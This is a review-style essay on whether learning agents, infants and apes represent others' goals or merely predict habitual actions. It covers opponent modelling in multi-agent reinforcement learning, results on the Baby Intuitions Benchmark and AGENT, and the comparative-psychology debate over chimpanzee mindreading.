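This game favours SOM because the partner's goal is part of the reward formula, so no player can do well without information about it. The Recipe game is a fairer comparison. Each player earns 1 for completing its own recipe and loses 0.1 for each item it takes but does not need. The opponent's recipe matters only because it indicates which scarce items the opponent will go for. Here the agent with a separate action predictor tied with the agent that had no model. The agent with the true goal beat SOM by a large margin, so SOM's estimates left much room for improvement. SOM began the competition with the pretrained network of the agent without a model, so its own policy was probably a good guide to how its opponents would play. It might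 not have that advantage against unfamiliar opponents.

In the Door game, one player has to stand on a switch that keeps the other's door open. SOM can infer which door is its partner's goal only after it has learned to play both roles, and it needed more steps to do so than in the other games. Across the three games, SOM inferred the correct goal and kept that inference until the end in 60–80% of episodes.

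A higher score shows that a player chose better moves, which it could do using information about a goal, a habit or a message code. We know that SOM used a goal estimate because its designers supplied an input for one and a list of possible values. Its success shows that a goal estimate is useful, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Results from the Coin game suggest that it would not, since two networks trained to predict actions did not learn to use the partner's colour, although the rewards favoured doing so. Those networks might still have encoded the colour without using it, but Raileanu and colleagues did not probe their hidden states.

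### Choosing what to predict

Later work compared a wider range of prediction targets. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four separate encoders to predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game and the player's own future reward. Another network learned to weight the four embeddings for the player's policy.

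No target was best in all four games, and a policy that used only one target did poorly in at least one of them. LIAM was among the best methods in a simplified form of poker, where a hand lasts two or three steps. A method that predicts future states did well at collecting food on a fully visible grid, but in one version of a chase with limited vision it scored below a player with no model of its opponents. The weighted combination generally matched or beat the best method in each game.

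In two of the four games, the encoder trained to predict the player's own future reward contributed most to the combined embedding. A linear probe identified the opponent more accurately from this encoder's embedding than from that of an untrained encoder of the same design. Learning to predict the player's reward had taught the encoder to distinguish opponents, although its training target included neither their actions nor their goals. The researchers call all four embeddings representations of "intent", but none of them necessarily represents an opponent's goals.

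### Learning to cooperate with varied co-players

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

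A player in this game has to predict how its co-player would respond to each of the player's possible moves, not only what the co-player will do next. Suppose one co-player always cooperates, while another cooperates at first and then copies the player's previous move. The two behave identically toward a player that has always cooperated. But a player that always defects would earn 200 against the first and only 2 against the second, where it could have earned 100 by cooperating.

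The learning agents were recurrent networks that could use the full history of the game. Each played half its games against another learning agent and half against a "tabular" agent. A tabular agent is defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents did not know which kind of co-player they faced. One version learned a policy directly from reward. Another learned to predict its own actions, observations and rewards, then simulated 15 rounds ahead to estimate the value of each choice.

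Both versions learned to cooperate with other learning agents. They ended up defecting against each other when Weis and colleagues removed the tabular agents from training. The same happened when the researchers told each agent at the start whether its co-player was a learning agent and, if not, gave it the co-player's five probabilities.

Weis and colleagues attribute this cooperation to agents adapting during a game. An agent that faces varied co-players has to work out each one's strategy and find a good reply. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, in which a co-player steers it into cooperating on unfavourable terms. When two agents try to extort each other, both become more cooperative. To test this, they froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Two such extorters then became more cooperative when trained against each other, although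 some runs of the version without a predictive model later collapsed into defection.

The designers did not build in a goal variable, and training put little pressure on the networks to develop one. A tabular agent has no goal, and its opening move and a count of its responses to each outcome are a sufficient statistic. The other learning agents maximise a reward, but they all have the same payoffs, so the compression argument, which requires goals to vary, does not apply. Agents can therefore adapt to their co-players, and even learn to influence them, in a setting where there are no differences in goals to represent.

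### Partners with labelled intentions

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained networks on labels for a partner's intentions. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. The aim is for an agent to work well with an unfamiliar partner without further training. A common method trains one agent, called a best response, to play with a pool of partners, but that agent may learn a compromise that suits no partner especially well.

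Ni and colleagues sorted ten training partners into groups according to how well they cooperated with one another's teammates, and trained a specialist for each group. They also trained one network to predict the intentions of partners in general, and another for each group to predict the intentions of its partners. During a game, their system compares the general network's predictions with those of each group's network and hands control to the specialist for the group with the closest match.

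When paired with partners that had trained separately, this system matched or beat the single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In one difficult kitchen, both methods improved as the number of training partners increased from 5 to 75, and the system with specialists improved more.

The "intentions" in this study are the partner's next high-level actions, such as taking an onion from the pile or delivering a soup. The researchers labelled each moment with the next such action the partner took, assuming that it had intended this and had not changed its mind. When they replaced the 44 labels with the game's six basic actions, the average score was only slightly lower. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having specialists and choosing among them, and ordinary action prediction guides that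 choice nearly as well.

These partners did differ in their reward functions, because the researchers had given each one random bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up a plate. Those differences would have allowed a direct test of whether the networks represent goals, by checking whether their hidden states predict which of two equally convenient tasks a partner will choose, including in a kitchen it has never used. Ni and colleagues measured only how well the pairs cooperated.

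Partners can also differ without having different goals. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob a letter from A to D. Bob guesses the number or declines to guess, and then sees the answer. Different pairs develop different codes. If each number has its own letter, there are 24 possible codes, and one revealed answer reduces them to six. Every Alice wants Bob to guess correctly, but Bob cannot decode her messages from knowing that goal alone.

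### When predicting actions is enough

A player can reply well without a goal variable if its partners keep the same policies, the same situations recur, and its reward doesn't depend directly on its partner's goal. A table of how the partners respond to each move it might make is then enough. The Coin game did not meet the third condition, because the player's reward depended directly on its partner's goal.

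In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) found that new situations are harder. Their demonstrator followed fixed rules, and in one task it took the shortest route through a gap in a wall. A passive learner, modelled on ToMnet, always saw the gap in the same place. An active learner could move pieces of the wall and received a reward when its internal summary of the demonstrator changed. Both learned to predict the demonstrator's actions, and the researchers then used these predictions to perform the tasks in new settings. The table shows the success rates of both learners and of a third that intervened at random.

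| Task | Passive learner | Random interventions | Learned interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through a gap | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Navigating a maze with doors | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Joining two coloured blocks | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Sorting ten numbers | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The passive learner could not tell "take the shortest route to the other side" from "follow this path". Interventions provided examples that distinguish the two, but the active learner's success in the new settings does not prove that it stored a goal. In the sorting task, the demonstrator applied a fixed procedure, and random changes to the numbers were almost enough for the learner to copy it.

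A new partner doesn't necessarily cause the same failure. If it resembles the training partners, the player can treat it as another member of that population, as the specialists in Overcooked did. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that all their methods generally scored lower against unseen opponents, but the differences between the methods stayed much the same. Action prediction should fail more badly if the new partner plans in a familiar way but has a goal that no training partner had. A player that stores goals separately from its planner could handle this case if it can represent the new goal.

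The effect of a change in payoffs depends on the method and on whose payoffs change. If only the player's own rewards change and the co-player keeps its policy, predictions of the co-player's actions remain correct, but an embedding trained on the player's old rewards may lack information about the co-player that the player now needs.

If a co-player's payoffs change, its past actions can become poor predictors of its future ones. Suppose two co-players in the prisoner's dilemma have defected in every round, one because it follows a table that specifies defection and the other because defecting pays more. The organisers then announce a bonus of 3 for cooperating. Against a cooperator, cooperating now pays 4 and defecting pays 2; against a defector, cooperating pays 2 and defecting pays 0. The co-player with the table continues to defect, while the payoff maximiser switches to cooperating.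 Their records up to that point are identical, so a player that predicts from the record alone must be wrong about at least one of them.

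## Tests in which goals and habits predict different actions

Developmental psychologists use conflict cases with infants, who cannot say what they expect someone to do. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) adapted several such experiments for neural networks in the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a standard set of tests for comparing systems.

The benchmark was based partly on Woodward's 1998 study, which is where the ball and the bear come from. Infants aged five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for the ball on the left. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though they had already seen that movement.

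György Gergely and colleagues (1995) removed an obstacle instead. They showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a big circle. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. Infants who had seen it take needless detours from the start showed no such difference.

Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise and call the method violation of expectation. In both experiments, an infant who had learned the agent's goal should be surprised by the ending that looks more like the earlier trials. An infant who had learned only the movement, or who liked looking at something new, would look longer at the other ending.

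### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

BIB consists of silent videos of simple shapes moving on a 10 × 10 grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which an actor behaves consistently, followed by a test trial with two alternative endings. An observer network is shown the eight trials and then predicts the test trial step by step. It passes if its largest prediction error at any step is greater for the ending that should be surprising. Each of the five main tasks has 1,000 pairs of endings, and guessing would score 50%.

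For training, the benchmark provides 28,000 background episodes, all with unsurprising endings:

- In 10,000, an actor walks to a single object somewhere on the grid.
- In another 10,000, two objects lie right next to the actor, which always chooses the same one.
- In 4,000, there is one nearby object, and a new actor replaces the first at some point.
- In the last 4,000, a removable green barrier shuts the actor in. The actor puts a key in a lock, the barrier disappears, and the actor goes to an object.

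No background episode shows an actor crossing the grid to choose between two objects. To predict this behavior, a network has to combine what it learned about routes from the first group with what it learned about preferences from the second.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks modelled on ToMnet, each of which compresses the eight trials into a character embedding. The averaging network encodes single moments separately, averages the encodings and predicts the actor's next move. The recurrent network also predicts the next move but reads each trial in order. The video network reads the trials in order too, but predicts the next frame of the video. All three did well on background episodes not used in training. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each passed.

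| Test | Ending that should be more surprising | Averaging | Recurrent | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | After a swap, the actor goes to the old place and so to the other object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | The familiar actor, not a new one, departs from the familiar actor's preference | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | The actor takes the other object although it could reach its favourite | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
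| Efficiency: path control | The actor repeats a detour it no longer needs | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: time control | The actor takes a detour that lasts as long as the efficient route | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | An actor that used to be efficient, not one that never was, takes a detour | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Key: no barrier | The actor fetches the key although there is no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
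| Key: irrelevant barrier | The actor fetches the key although the barrier is not in its way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Key: blocking barrier | The actor fetches the key when the barrier does not block the object, rather than when it does | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

### What the networks had learned

The averaging network's 26.3% on the preference test is more informative than the other two scores, which are close to chance. Guessing on 1,000 pairs would give about 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 16, whereas this network got only about 263. It must have used the familiarisation trials, since ignoring them would have left it near 50%. It had learned where the actor went, not which object the actor wanted, so after the swap it usually predicted that the actor would walk to the old location.

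The eight trials alone could not have corrected this error, because the favourite object was always in roughly the same position, like the ball on the left in Woodward's study. But the background episodes could have, because actors in them kept going to the same object wherever it appeared. This is why Gandhi and colleagues found the result surprising.

The recurrent and video networks mostly ignored the actor's preference and predicted in about 70% of trials that the actor would walk to the nearest object. Because the designers had balanced the distances, this prediction is right about half the time. A fourth network scored only 45.7%, even though it received a reward signal based on the actor's distance from its goal.

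The networks were nearly perfect at predicting efficient paths, even when the actor had made the same detour in all eight familiarisation trials and no longer needed it. So they did not simply copy habits. However, every actor in the background episodes moved efficiently, so a network can pass this test without learning anything about the actor being tested. The irrational-agent test does depend on the actor's past behaviour, and the recurrent and video networks were close to chance on it. They predicted efficient movement even from actors that had made needless detours eight times.

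A route-finder that always aimed at the nearest object would produce most of these results. Its target would not be a goal variable, because it would not depend on what the particular actor pursues.

The networks seem to have used a similar shortcut in the key-and-lock task, predicting that the actor would walk directly to the object. That prediction is right when there is no barrier, and all three networks scored about 99% in that case. It is wrong when the barrier blocks the way, and there they scored between 47% and 63%. The barrier always enclosed the actor in the background episodes but encloses the object in the test, and the networks apparently had not learned what the key was for.

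### The same tests with infants

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed BIB videos to 11-month-olds over video calls. The first experiment used two of the tasks with 26 infants. The second, which was preregistered, used six tasks with 58 infants, of whom 47 to 49 contributed data to each task. The last frame of each video stayed on screen for a minute or until the infant looked away for two seconds, whichever came first.

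The infants passed the preference and efficient-path tests in both experiments, though the preference result in the second was barely significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.008 for efficient paths). They showed no significant difference on the other four tasks. On the multi-agent test, they tended to look longer at the ending meant to be unsurprising, perhaps because an unfamiliar shape had just appeared. On the test with a key, they may not have understood the tool, which they had never handled.

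The three networks failed the preference test and passed the efficient-path test by a wider margin than the infants did. Stojnić and colleagues found simpler explanations for the cases where the networks seemed to do better than infants. On the inaccessible-goal test, for example, the video network may have learned that actors walk to objects and that walls block them. If so, it would make smaller errors when only one object was within reach, whatever the actor preferred.

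The comparison is least clear for irrational actors. The 2021 paper criticised the networks for expecting efficiency from actors that had never shown it, while the 2023 paper criticised them for not expecting it. The two studies used different pairs of endings. The 2021 pair showed an efficient and an inefficient actor both taking a detour, and the 2023 pair showed an actor that had always been inefficient taking either a short path or a detour.

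Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even this actor to become efficient in a new setting. Their evidence is weak. The infants' looking times did not differ significantly on this task, and they infer the expectation from the lack of a significant difference between this task and the one with an efficient actor. Earlier infant studies also disagree, so it isn't clear which answer a network should give.

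Across all six tasks, the networks' pattern of surprise differed from the infants' by 0.297 (video), 0.319 (recurrent) and 0.492 (averaging), where zero is a perfect match. A network with equal surprise at every ending would have scored 0.143, a closer match than any of the three, partly because the infants' surprise differed little between endings on four of the tasks.

### Systems with higher scores

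In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) applied inverse planning to BIB. Their model assigns each actor a probability of choosing each object and an efficiency level, which corresponds to β in noisy rationality. It starts by treating the objects as equally likely choices and carries what it learns from one trial to the next. If an actor walks to the ball in all eight trials with two objects, the model's probability that the actor will choose the ball again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9.

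The probability of "ball" then falls from 0.9 to nearly zero if the actor walks to the bear, but rises by at most 0.1 if it walks to the ball. The model counts a large shift in this probability, or in its estimate of the actor's efficiency, as surprise. It also counts moves that neither the actor's goal nor its efficiency explains.

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a transformer to predict videos. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built a network called IRENE that receives each scene as a graph. Every actor, object and barrier is a node with a type, position, colour and shape, and the links describe relations such as being adjacent or aligned.

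The next table compares the three systems. For the two networks, surprise is again the largest prediction error in a trial.

| Test | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: path control | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: time control | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
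| Efficiency: irrational agent | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key: no barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Key: irrelevant barrier | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Key: blocking barrier | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The Bayesian model is the only one that does well on every test, but its designers also gave it the most help. They supplied the exact contents of each scene, the rules of movement, a route-finding algorithm and the assumption that actors ignore objects they cannot reach. They also calibrated its measure of surprise on 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test and included implausible endings, which the background episodes never contain. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because of its strong assumptions and tailored measure of surprise. It could not have made the averaging network's mistake, because its list of possible goals contained only objects, not places. A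 built-in goal variable and planner are therefore enough to pass these tests.

The video transformer had much less help, receiving only video frames, plus the actor's position as a training target. It still learned to predict that an actor would follow its favourite object to a new place. Its score on the preference test rises to 82.1% when surprise is measured by average error. This is the best evidence from BIB that a network can learn to base its predictions on the object rather than the place without being told to.

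However, the transformer did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight. When Hein and Diepold removed small pieces of that trial one at a time, the most influential piece came from the trial's last two frames in 52.6% of cases. The network may therefore have relied mainly on which object the actor had just reached.

IRENE's scores are harder to interpret. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude from the multi-agent test that IRENE associates preferences with particular agents, but it scored no better than chance on the preference test. This might be because objects move around during familiarisation in the multi-agent test but stay in place in the preference test.

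A variant of IRENE whose graph contained only relations between neighbouring things makes that explanation less convincing. Its score rose to 98.2% on the multi-agent test and 99.7% on the irrational-agent test, but fell to 31.7% on path control. The variant made larger errors on efficient routes than on needless detours, so it is very unlikely to have passed the irrational-agent test by understanding efficiency. Both endings in that test show a detour, and the familiarisation trials differ in whether a barrier stood in the way. A network could pass just by making larger errors after trials with such a barrier.

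### AGENT and new kinds of situation

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tests related abilities with 8,400 animations of an actor among walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. The benchmark's four scenarios cover preferences between objects, efficient action, obstacles hidden behind a screen, and how much effort the actor will make to reach an object.

In the effort scenario, the actor climbs a medium obstacle to reach one object but gives up when the obstacle is harder. It climbs an easy obstacle to reach a second object but gives up at a medium one. Then both objects appear together. The observer has seen the actor reach each object once but never choose between them, so it has to infer the actor's preference from the effort the actor was willing to make for each.

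Shu and colleagues compared ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet that reads scenes as graphs, with a Bayesian model that has a built-in planner and physics simulator. Both models received the true positions and types of everything in the scene. The Bayesian model was also built on the assumption that actors pursue objects, and it used the training videos only to estimate quantities such as how much effort movement takes. Individual people ordered 91% of pairs correctly, and the average ratings of ten people ordered every pair correctly.

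| Training | ToMnet-G | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| All types of trial | 90% | 96% |
| All types in a scenario except the one tested | 65% | 94% |
| All scenarios except the one tested | 71% | 94% |

ToMnet-G was about as accurate as a person when the tests resembled its training, but some of its success came from using the difficulty of the obstacles as a cue. It was always right about preferences when the less-liked object was behind a harder obstacle, where the rule "avoid the hard obstacle" also gives the right answer. When both objects were equally hard to reach, so that only the preference could give the right answer, it was right only 57% or 67% of the time, depending on the earlier trials.

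ToMnet-G did poorly on some types of trial that were left out of its training. In one type, the surprising video shows the actor passing through a solid wall. Without training on that type, ToMnet-G ordered only 5% of pairs correctly. Like the averaging network's 26.3%, this score is far enough below chance to suggest that the network had learned a specific wrong rule, in this case that actors take the straightest path whatever is in the way. In the effort scenario, ToMnet-G scored 48% on types it had not trained on, compared with 94% for the Bayesian model.

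These results bear on the earlier question of whether ToMnet works out an actor's preferences or stores a routine for each type of actor. ToMnet-G learned to weigh effort against preference in situations like those in its training, but not in new ones. A network with a general planner and a separate goal variable should do so in both.

### Newer tests and larger models

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) added eight tasks in the style of BIB. Two of them test whether an observer attributes goals only to things that act. In Woodward's experiments, five-month-olds expected a hand, but not a mechanical claw, to keep reaching for the same toy. In the new version, a shape either starts moving by itself or moves only after a rotating spinner hits it. When the two target objects change places,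 a shape that moved by itself should go to the same object as before, while a shape that was pushed has no preference and should be relatively more likely to end up in the old place. This control detects a network that treats every moving shape as having a goal.

Two other tasks test beliefs. An actor always finds its object in the same room, until a second actor moves the object to another room. The first actor should search the old room if it was away during the move, and the new room if it saw the move. A network that follows habit passes only the task in which the actor was away, and one with a goal variable but no belief variable passes only the task in which the actor saw the move. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on background episodes from both benchmarks. It generally did better on BIB than earlier networks, but did poorly on the new tasks.

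All these networks were small and trained for the benchmarks. We can't tell from their scores how today's large vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, would do. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) found that such models were better at understanding someone's intentions than at working out what that person could see.

*BabyVision* (2026) tested large multimodal models on 388 questions about basic visual skills that people acquire early in life, and in January 2026 the models scored far below people. Such models have improved quickly since then. A model that cannot track where each shape moved would fail BIB even if it represented agents' goals correctly.

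### Other reasons for passing and failing

After a swap, the rule "go to the object the actor reached last" gives the same answer as a goal, so a network could pass the preference test by following it. To separate the two, researchers could show an actor choosing the ball seven times and then, with the ball walled in, taking the bear. When both toys are within reach again, the rule predicts the bear and the goal predicts the ball. A sceptic could then propose "the object it reached most often", but that rule gives no answer in AGENT's effort scenario. (Researchers on animal minds have long argued about whether any series of behavioural tests could exclude every such rule.)

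Leaving relevant episodes out of training can raise a network's score. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE without any of the key-and-lock episodes, its average on the three key tests rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. This version tended to ignore barriers and predict that the agent would walk straight to the object, which is correct in two of the three tests.

Networks can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to goals. Gandhi and colleagues made three-dimensional versions of most of their videos, with the same events on the same layouts. The video network's score on path control fell from 99.2% to 66.3%, although the same paths were efficient in both versions. The researchers suggest that a network trained to predict pixels has more difficulty tracking movement in depth. The recurrent networks may likewise have failed the preference test because its trials were longer. In training,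 the actor was right next to the two objects and reached one quickly, but in the test it had to cross the grid.

The video transformer made this kind of error too. In the multi-agent test, Hein and Diepold found that it drew the familiar actor in place of the new one in 27.9% of cases. When it confused the two actors, it could not have predicted different choices for them, even if it had stored a preference for each.

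## The same dispute over animals and people

Researchers who study animal minds have argued over goals and habits for decades. Whenever an animal seemed to understand what another saw or wanted, a sceptic could point to a rule about observable behaviour that would produce the same response.

### A rule behind every inference

Much of the dispute concerns experiments in which chimpanzees compete for food. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an influential series that Michael Tomasello's group in Leipzig published in 2001. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited behind doors on opposite sides of an enclosure. A person placed food on the subordinate's side of one of two obstacles. The subordinate always saw this, but the dominant's door was sometimes closed. The researchers then let both animals in, giving the subordinate a head start.

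Subordinate chimpanzees were more likely to get the food, and less likely to hold back, if the dominant's door was closed while the person placed or moved the food. The same was true if the dominant that came in was not the one that had watched. The Leipzig group concluded that chimpanzees understand something about the connection between seeing and knowing.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that a subordinate can work out what the dominant saw only from observable cues, such as whether the dominant was present and facing the food. The subordinate could predict the dominant's next move just as well with a rule that links those cues directly to the move. The table applies both explanations to the three results.

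| What happened | Inference about the mind | Rule about behaviour | Both predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant watched | It saw the food, so it knows where it is | It was facing the food, so it will go there | Hold back |
| The food moved while the dominant's door was closed | It did not see the move, so it doesn't know | It was not facing the food's new place, so it probably won't go there | Go for the food |
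| Joe watched, but Mary comes in | Mary saw nothing, so she doesn't know | Mary was not present, so she probably won't go there | Go for the food |

Suppose an animal infers a mental state m from cues c, so that m = f(c), and then expects the action a = g(m). The rule h(c) = g(f(c)) predicts the same action from the same cues without the mental state. No experiment that varies only the cues and records only the responses can show whether the animal infers the mental state or follows the rule. Penn and Povinelli made this argument in 2007 against all the evidence for theory of mind in animals.

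The sceptics Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees do more than react to stimuli. They think a chimpanzee probably has an abstract category such as "threat display", which covers many different movements and lets it expect a charge. They deny that mental states give a simpler explanation, because an animal that infers mental states must have the behavioural categories as well. They suggest that humans may have inherited the same categories and later evolved a second system that reinterprets behaviour in terms of minds. People would then attribute mental states to chimpanzees whether or not chimpanzees attribute them to each other.

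Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, objects that a hypothesis does not lose its support just because someone can think of an alternative. This reply works better against a vague alternative than a specific one. Suppose the mental-state hypothesis gives the observed result a probability of 0.9. A sceptic who says only that "some rule" explains the data would have found a rule for the opposite result too, so the sceptic's hypothesis gives each result a probability of 0.5. The data then favour the mental-state hypothesis by 1.8 to one. But if the sceptic names the rule in advance and it also gives the observed result a probability of 0.9, the data favour neither side. An example is the rule "A dominant that was facing the food will go for it", which a subordinate chimpanzee has good reason to learn.

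### One variable or twelve links

The primatologist Andrew Whiten proposed a way to tell the hypotheses apart, which Heyes discusses at length. It starts from the number of rules an animal would need. Several cues can indicate that a chimpanzee, B, knows there is food at place X: B hid it there, B watched another animal hide it, or B watched another animal glance at X. Suppose B sniffing at X is a fourth cue. B's knowledge also affects how an observer should respond. If B is a dominant rival, it is not worth racing to X or pretending that X is empty. If B is a partner, the observer doesn't need to call B to the food.

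Linking each of the four cues directly to each of the three responses takes 4 × 3 = 12 links. If all the cues instead feed one intervening variable, "B knows there is food at X", and that variable controls all the responses, 4 + 3 = 7 links are enough. This is a small example of the compression argument. The variable saves no links with two cues and two responses, since both arrangements need four, but with ten of each it reduces the total from 100 to 20.

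The two arrangements also predict different things about learning. Suppose a chimpanzee learns one response to a new, fifth cue. With separate links it would still have to learn the other two responses, but with an intervening variable it should make them straight away. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls Whiten's proposal the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept.

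However, a variable does not have to be about a mind to reduce the number of links. "B will go to X" also connects four cues to three responses with seven links, and Povinelli and Vonk already accept that chimpanzees have variables of this sort. "B will go to X" and "B knows there is food at X" differ only when something else affects what B does. If B has just eaten, the first is wrong, but the second is still right, and an observer can combine it with what B wants to predict B's action correctly. To show that an animal has the variable for knowledge, an experiment would have to change B's knowledge and B's wants separately.

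Passing a transfer test is not conclusive either. Heyes points out that a new cue may resemble a familiar one, or the animal may have encountered both together. A chimpanzee that hides food at X probably also glances at X, so a glance could trigger the memory of hiding and, with it, the learned response. Rats form indirect associations of this kind.

An animal can also learn a new rule during the test. In 1990 Povinelli and two colleagues trained chimpanzees to choose between cups that two people pointed to, one of whom had been in the room when the food was put in a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to follow that person. In the transfer test both people were in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees more often chose the cup that the person without the bag pointed to. A later analysis showed that they had performed at chance in the first five trials, so they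 had probably learned to avoid the person with the bag during the test.

### When the subject's own experience is the only clue

Povinelli and Vonk accept that one kind of experiment could avoid their objection. Adapting an idea of Heyes's, they imagine a chimpanzee who plays with two buckets. She can see through the blue one when it is over her head, but not through the red one. She then meets two people, each wearing one of the buckets, and begs from one of them. The colours are arbitrary and she has never seen anyone wear such a bucket before, so she has no rule about other people's behaviour to apply. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she must be drawing on her own experience.

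Researchers call this the goggles test, and its early results were mixed. Chimpanzees did not beg more from a person in a see-through mask than from one in an opaque mask. But when competing for food, they preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the method with a false-belief test. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes with a cloth barrier while an experimenter held objects and food beside and behind the cloth. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes. For the other 24, it was a mesh that looked identical from a distance but that they could see through up close.

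The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. A person in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while an actor looked on. The actor then went behind a barrier of the same appearance. The costumed figure moved the object to the other box, took it out again and left with it. The actor came back and reached towards a point between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the ape looked. The researchers scored each ape by

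(time on the first box − time on the second box) / (total time on both boxes),

so an ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score 0.5.

Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked more at the first box, where the actor had last seen the object (p = 0.019). Apes that had experienced it as see-through showed no preference (p = 0.42), and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). One would expect this difference if the apes used their own experience to judge what the actor could see.

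The evidence is not strong. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. A second measure, which box an ape looked at first, showed no difference between the groups (p = 0.46). Kano and colleagues had considered testing every ape with both kinds of barrier, but dropped the plan after a black version frightened one chimpanzee and proved hard to see through. They analysed only the trials with white barriers.

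Even if the result is reliable, sceptics can offer another explanation. The philosopher Robert Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner argued that an animal could learn from the goggles test that a barrier is opaque, which is a fact about the barrier rather than anyone's experience. It could then apply a familiar rule that agents look for things where they last had a clear line of sight to them. The barrier's opacity becomes one more cue in c. Kano and colleagues concede this possibility, but reply that the older rule, that agents look for things where they last saw them, cannot easily explain why two groups expected different things from the same video. Heyes adds that nobody has independent evidence that animals have the concept of opacity Lurz describes.

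By this stage the two explanations are very similar. An ape that follows the line-of-sight rule has to remember where the actor last had a clear view of the object, keep this separate from where the object is now, and use it to predict where the actor will search. Butterfill and Apperly call such a record a registration and count it as a minimal form of theory of mind. In a network, such a record would count as a belief variable.

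The ability does not seem to be common to all social animals. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a similar experiment with dogs. The ape study did not end the dispute either, as Vonk (2020) still writes of chimpanzees' apparent inability to make inferences about unobservable causes.

### General-purpose processes

Heyes thinks both sides are wrong to look for alternatives among behavioural rules, because these come from common sense and researchers can invent them without limit. She proposes looking instead at processes of attention, memory and learning that psychologists have already established in other experiments and that are not specific to other agents. She calls this submentalising.

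One of Heyes's examples comes from research on human adults. People counted dots on the walls of a pictured room in which a human figure faced one way. They were slower and made more mistakes when some of the dots were behind the figure, which looked like evidence that they automatically registered what the figure could see. Heyes and her colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, which can't see but does direct attention to one side, and found an equally strong effect.

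Heyes offers a similar explanation for an experiment on ravens by Thomas Bugnyar. Each raven saw food go into two hiding places, with a different rival in view each time. When it later faced one of the rivals, it tended to go first to the place that this rival had watched. It did not do so if a curtain had blocked the rival's view of the food, although the raven could still see the rival through a window. Heyes suggests that the sight of a rival reminded the raven where food went in while that rival was in view, and that a rival seen through the window was a weaker reminder because it looked different once the curtain was gone. One could test this by keeping the curtain but putting the food where the rival could see it through the window. A raven that tracks lines of sight should then go first to the place the rival had watched, while one that relies on reminders should not.

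Even the food-competition results may have a simpler explanation. A dominant animal that knows where the food is may move towards it faster and scare off the subordinate, so that the subordinate is reacting to its rival's current behaviour. Heyes also notes that another laboratory had difficulty repeating the findings, but according to *Vicarious representation*, later experiments with sufficient controls replicated the basic preference for food that the dominant cannot see.

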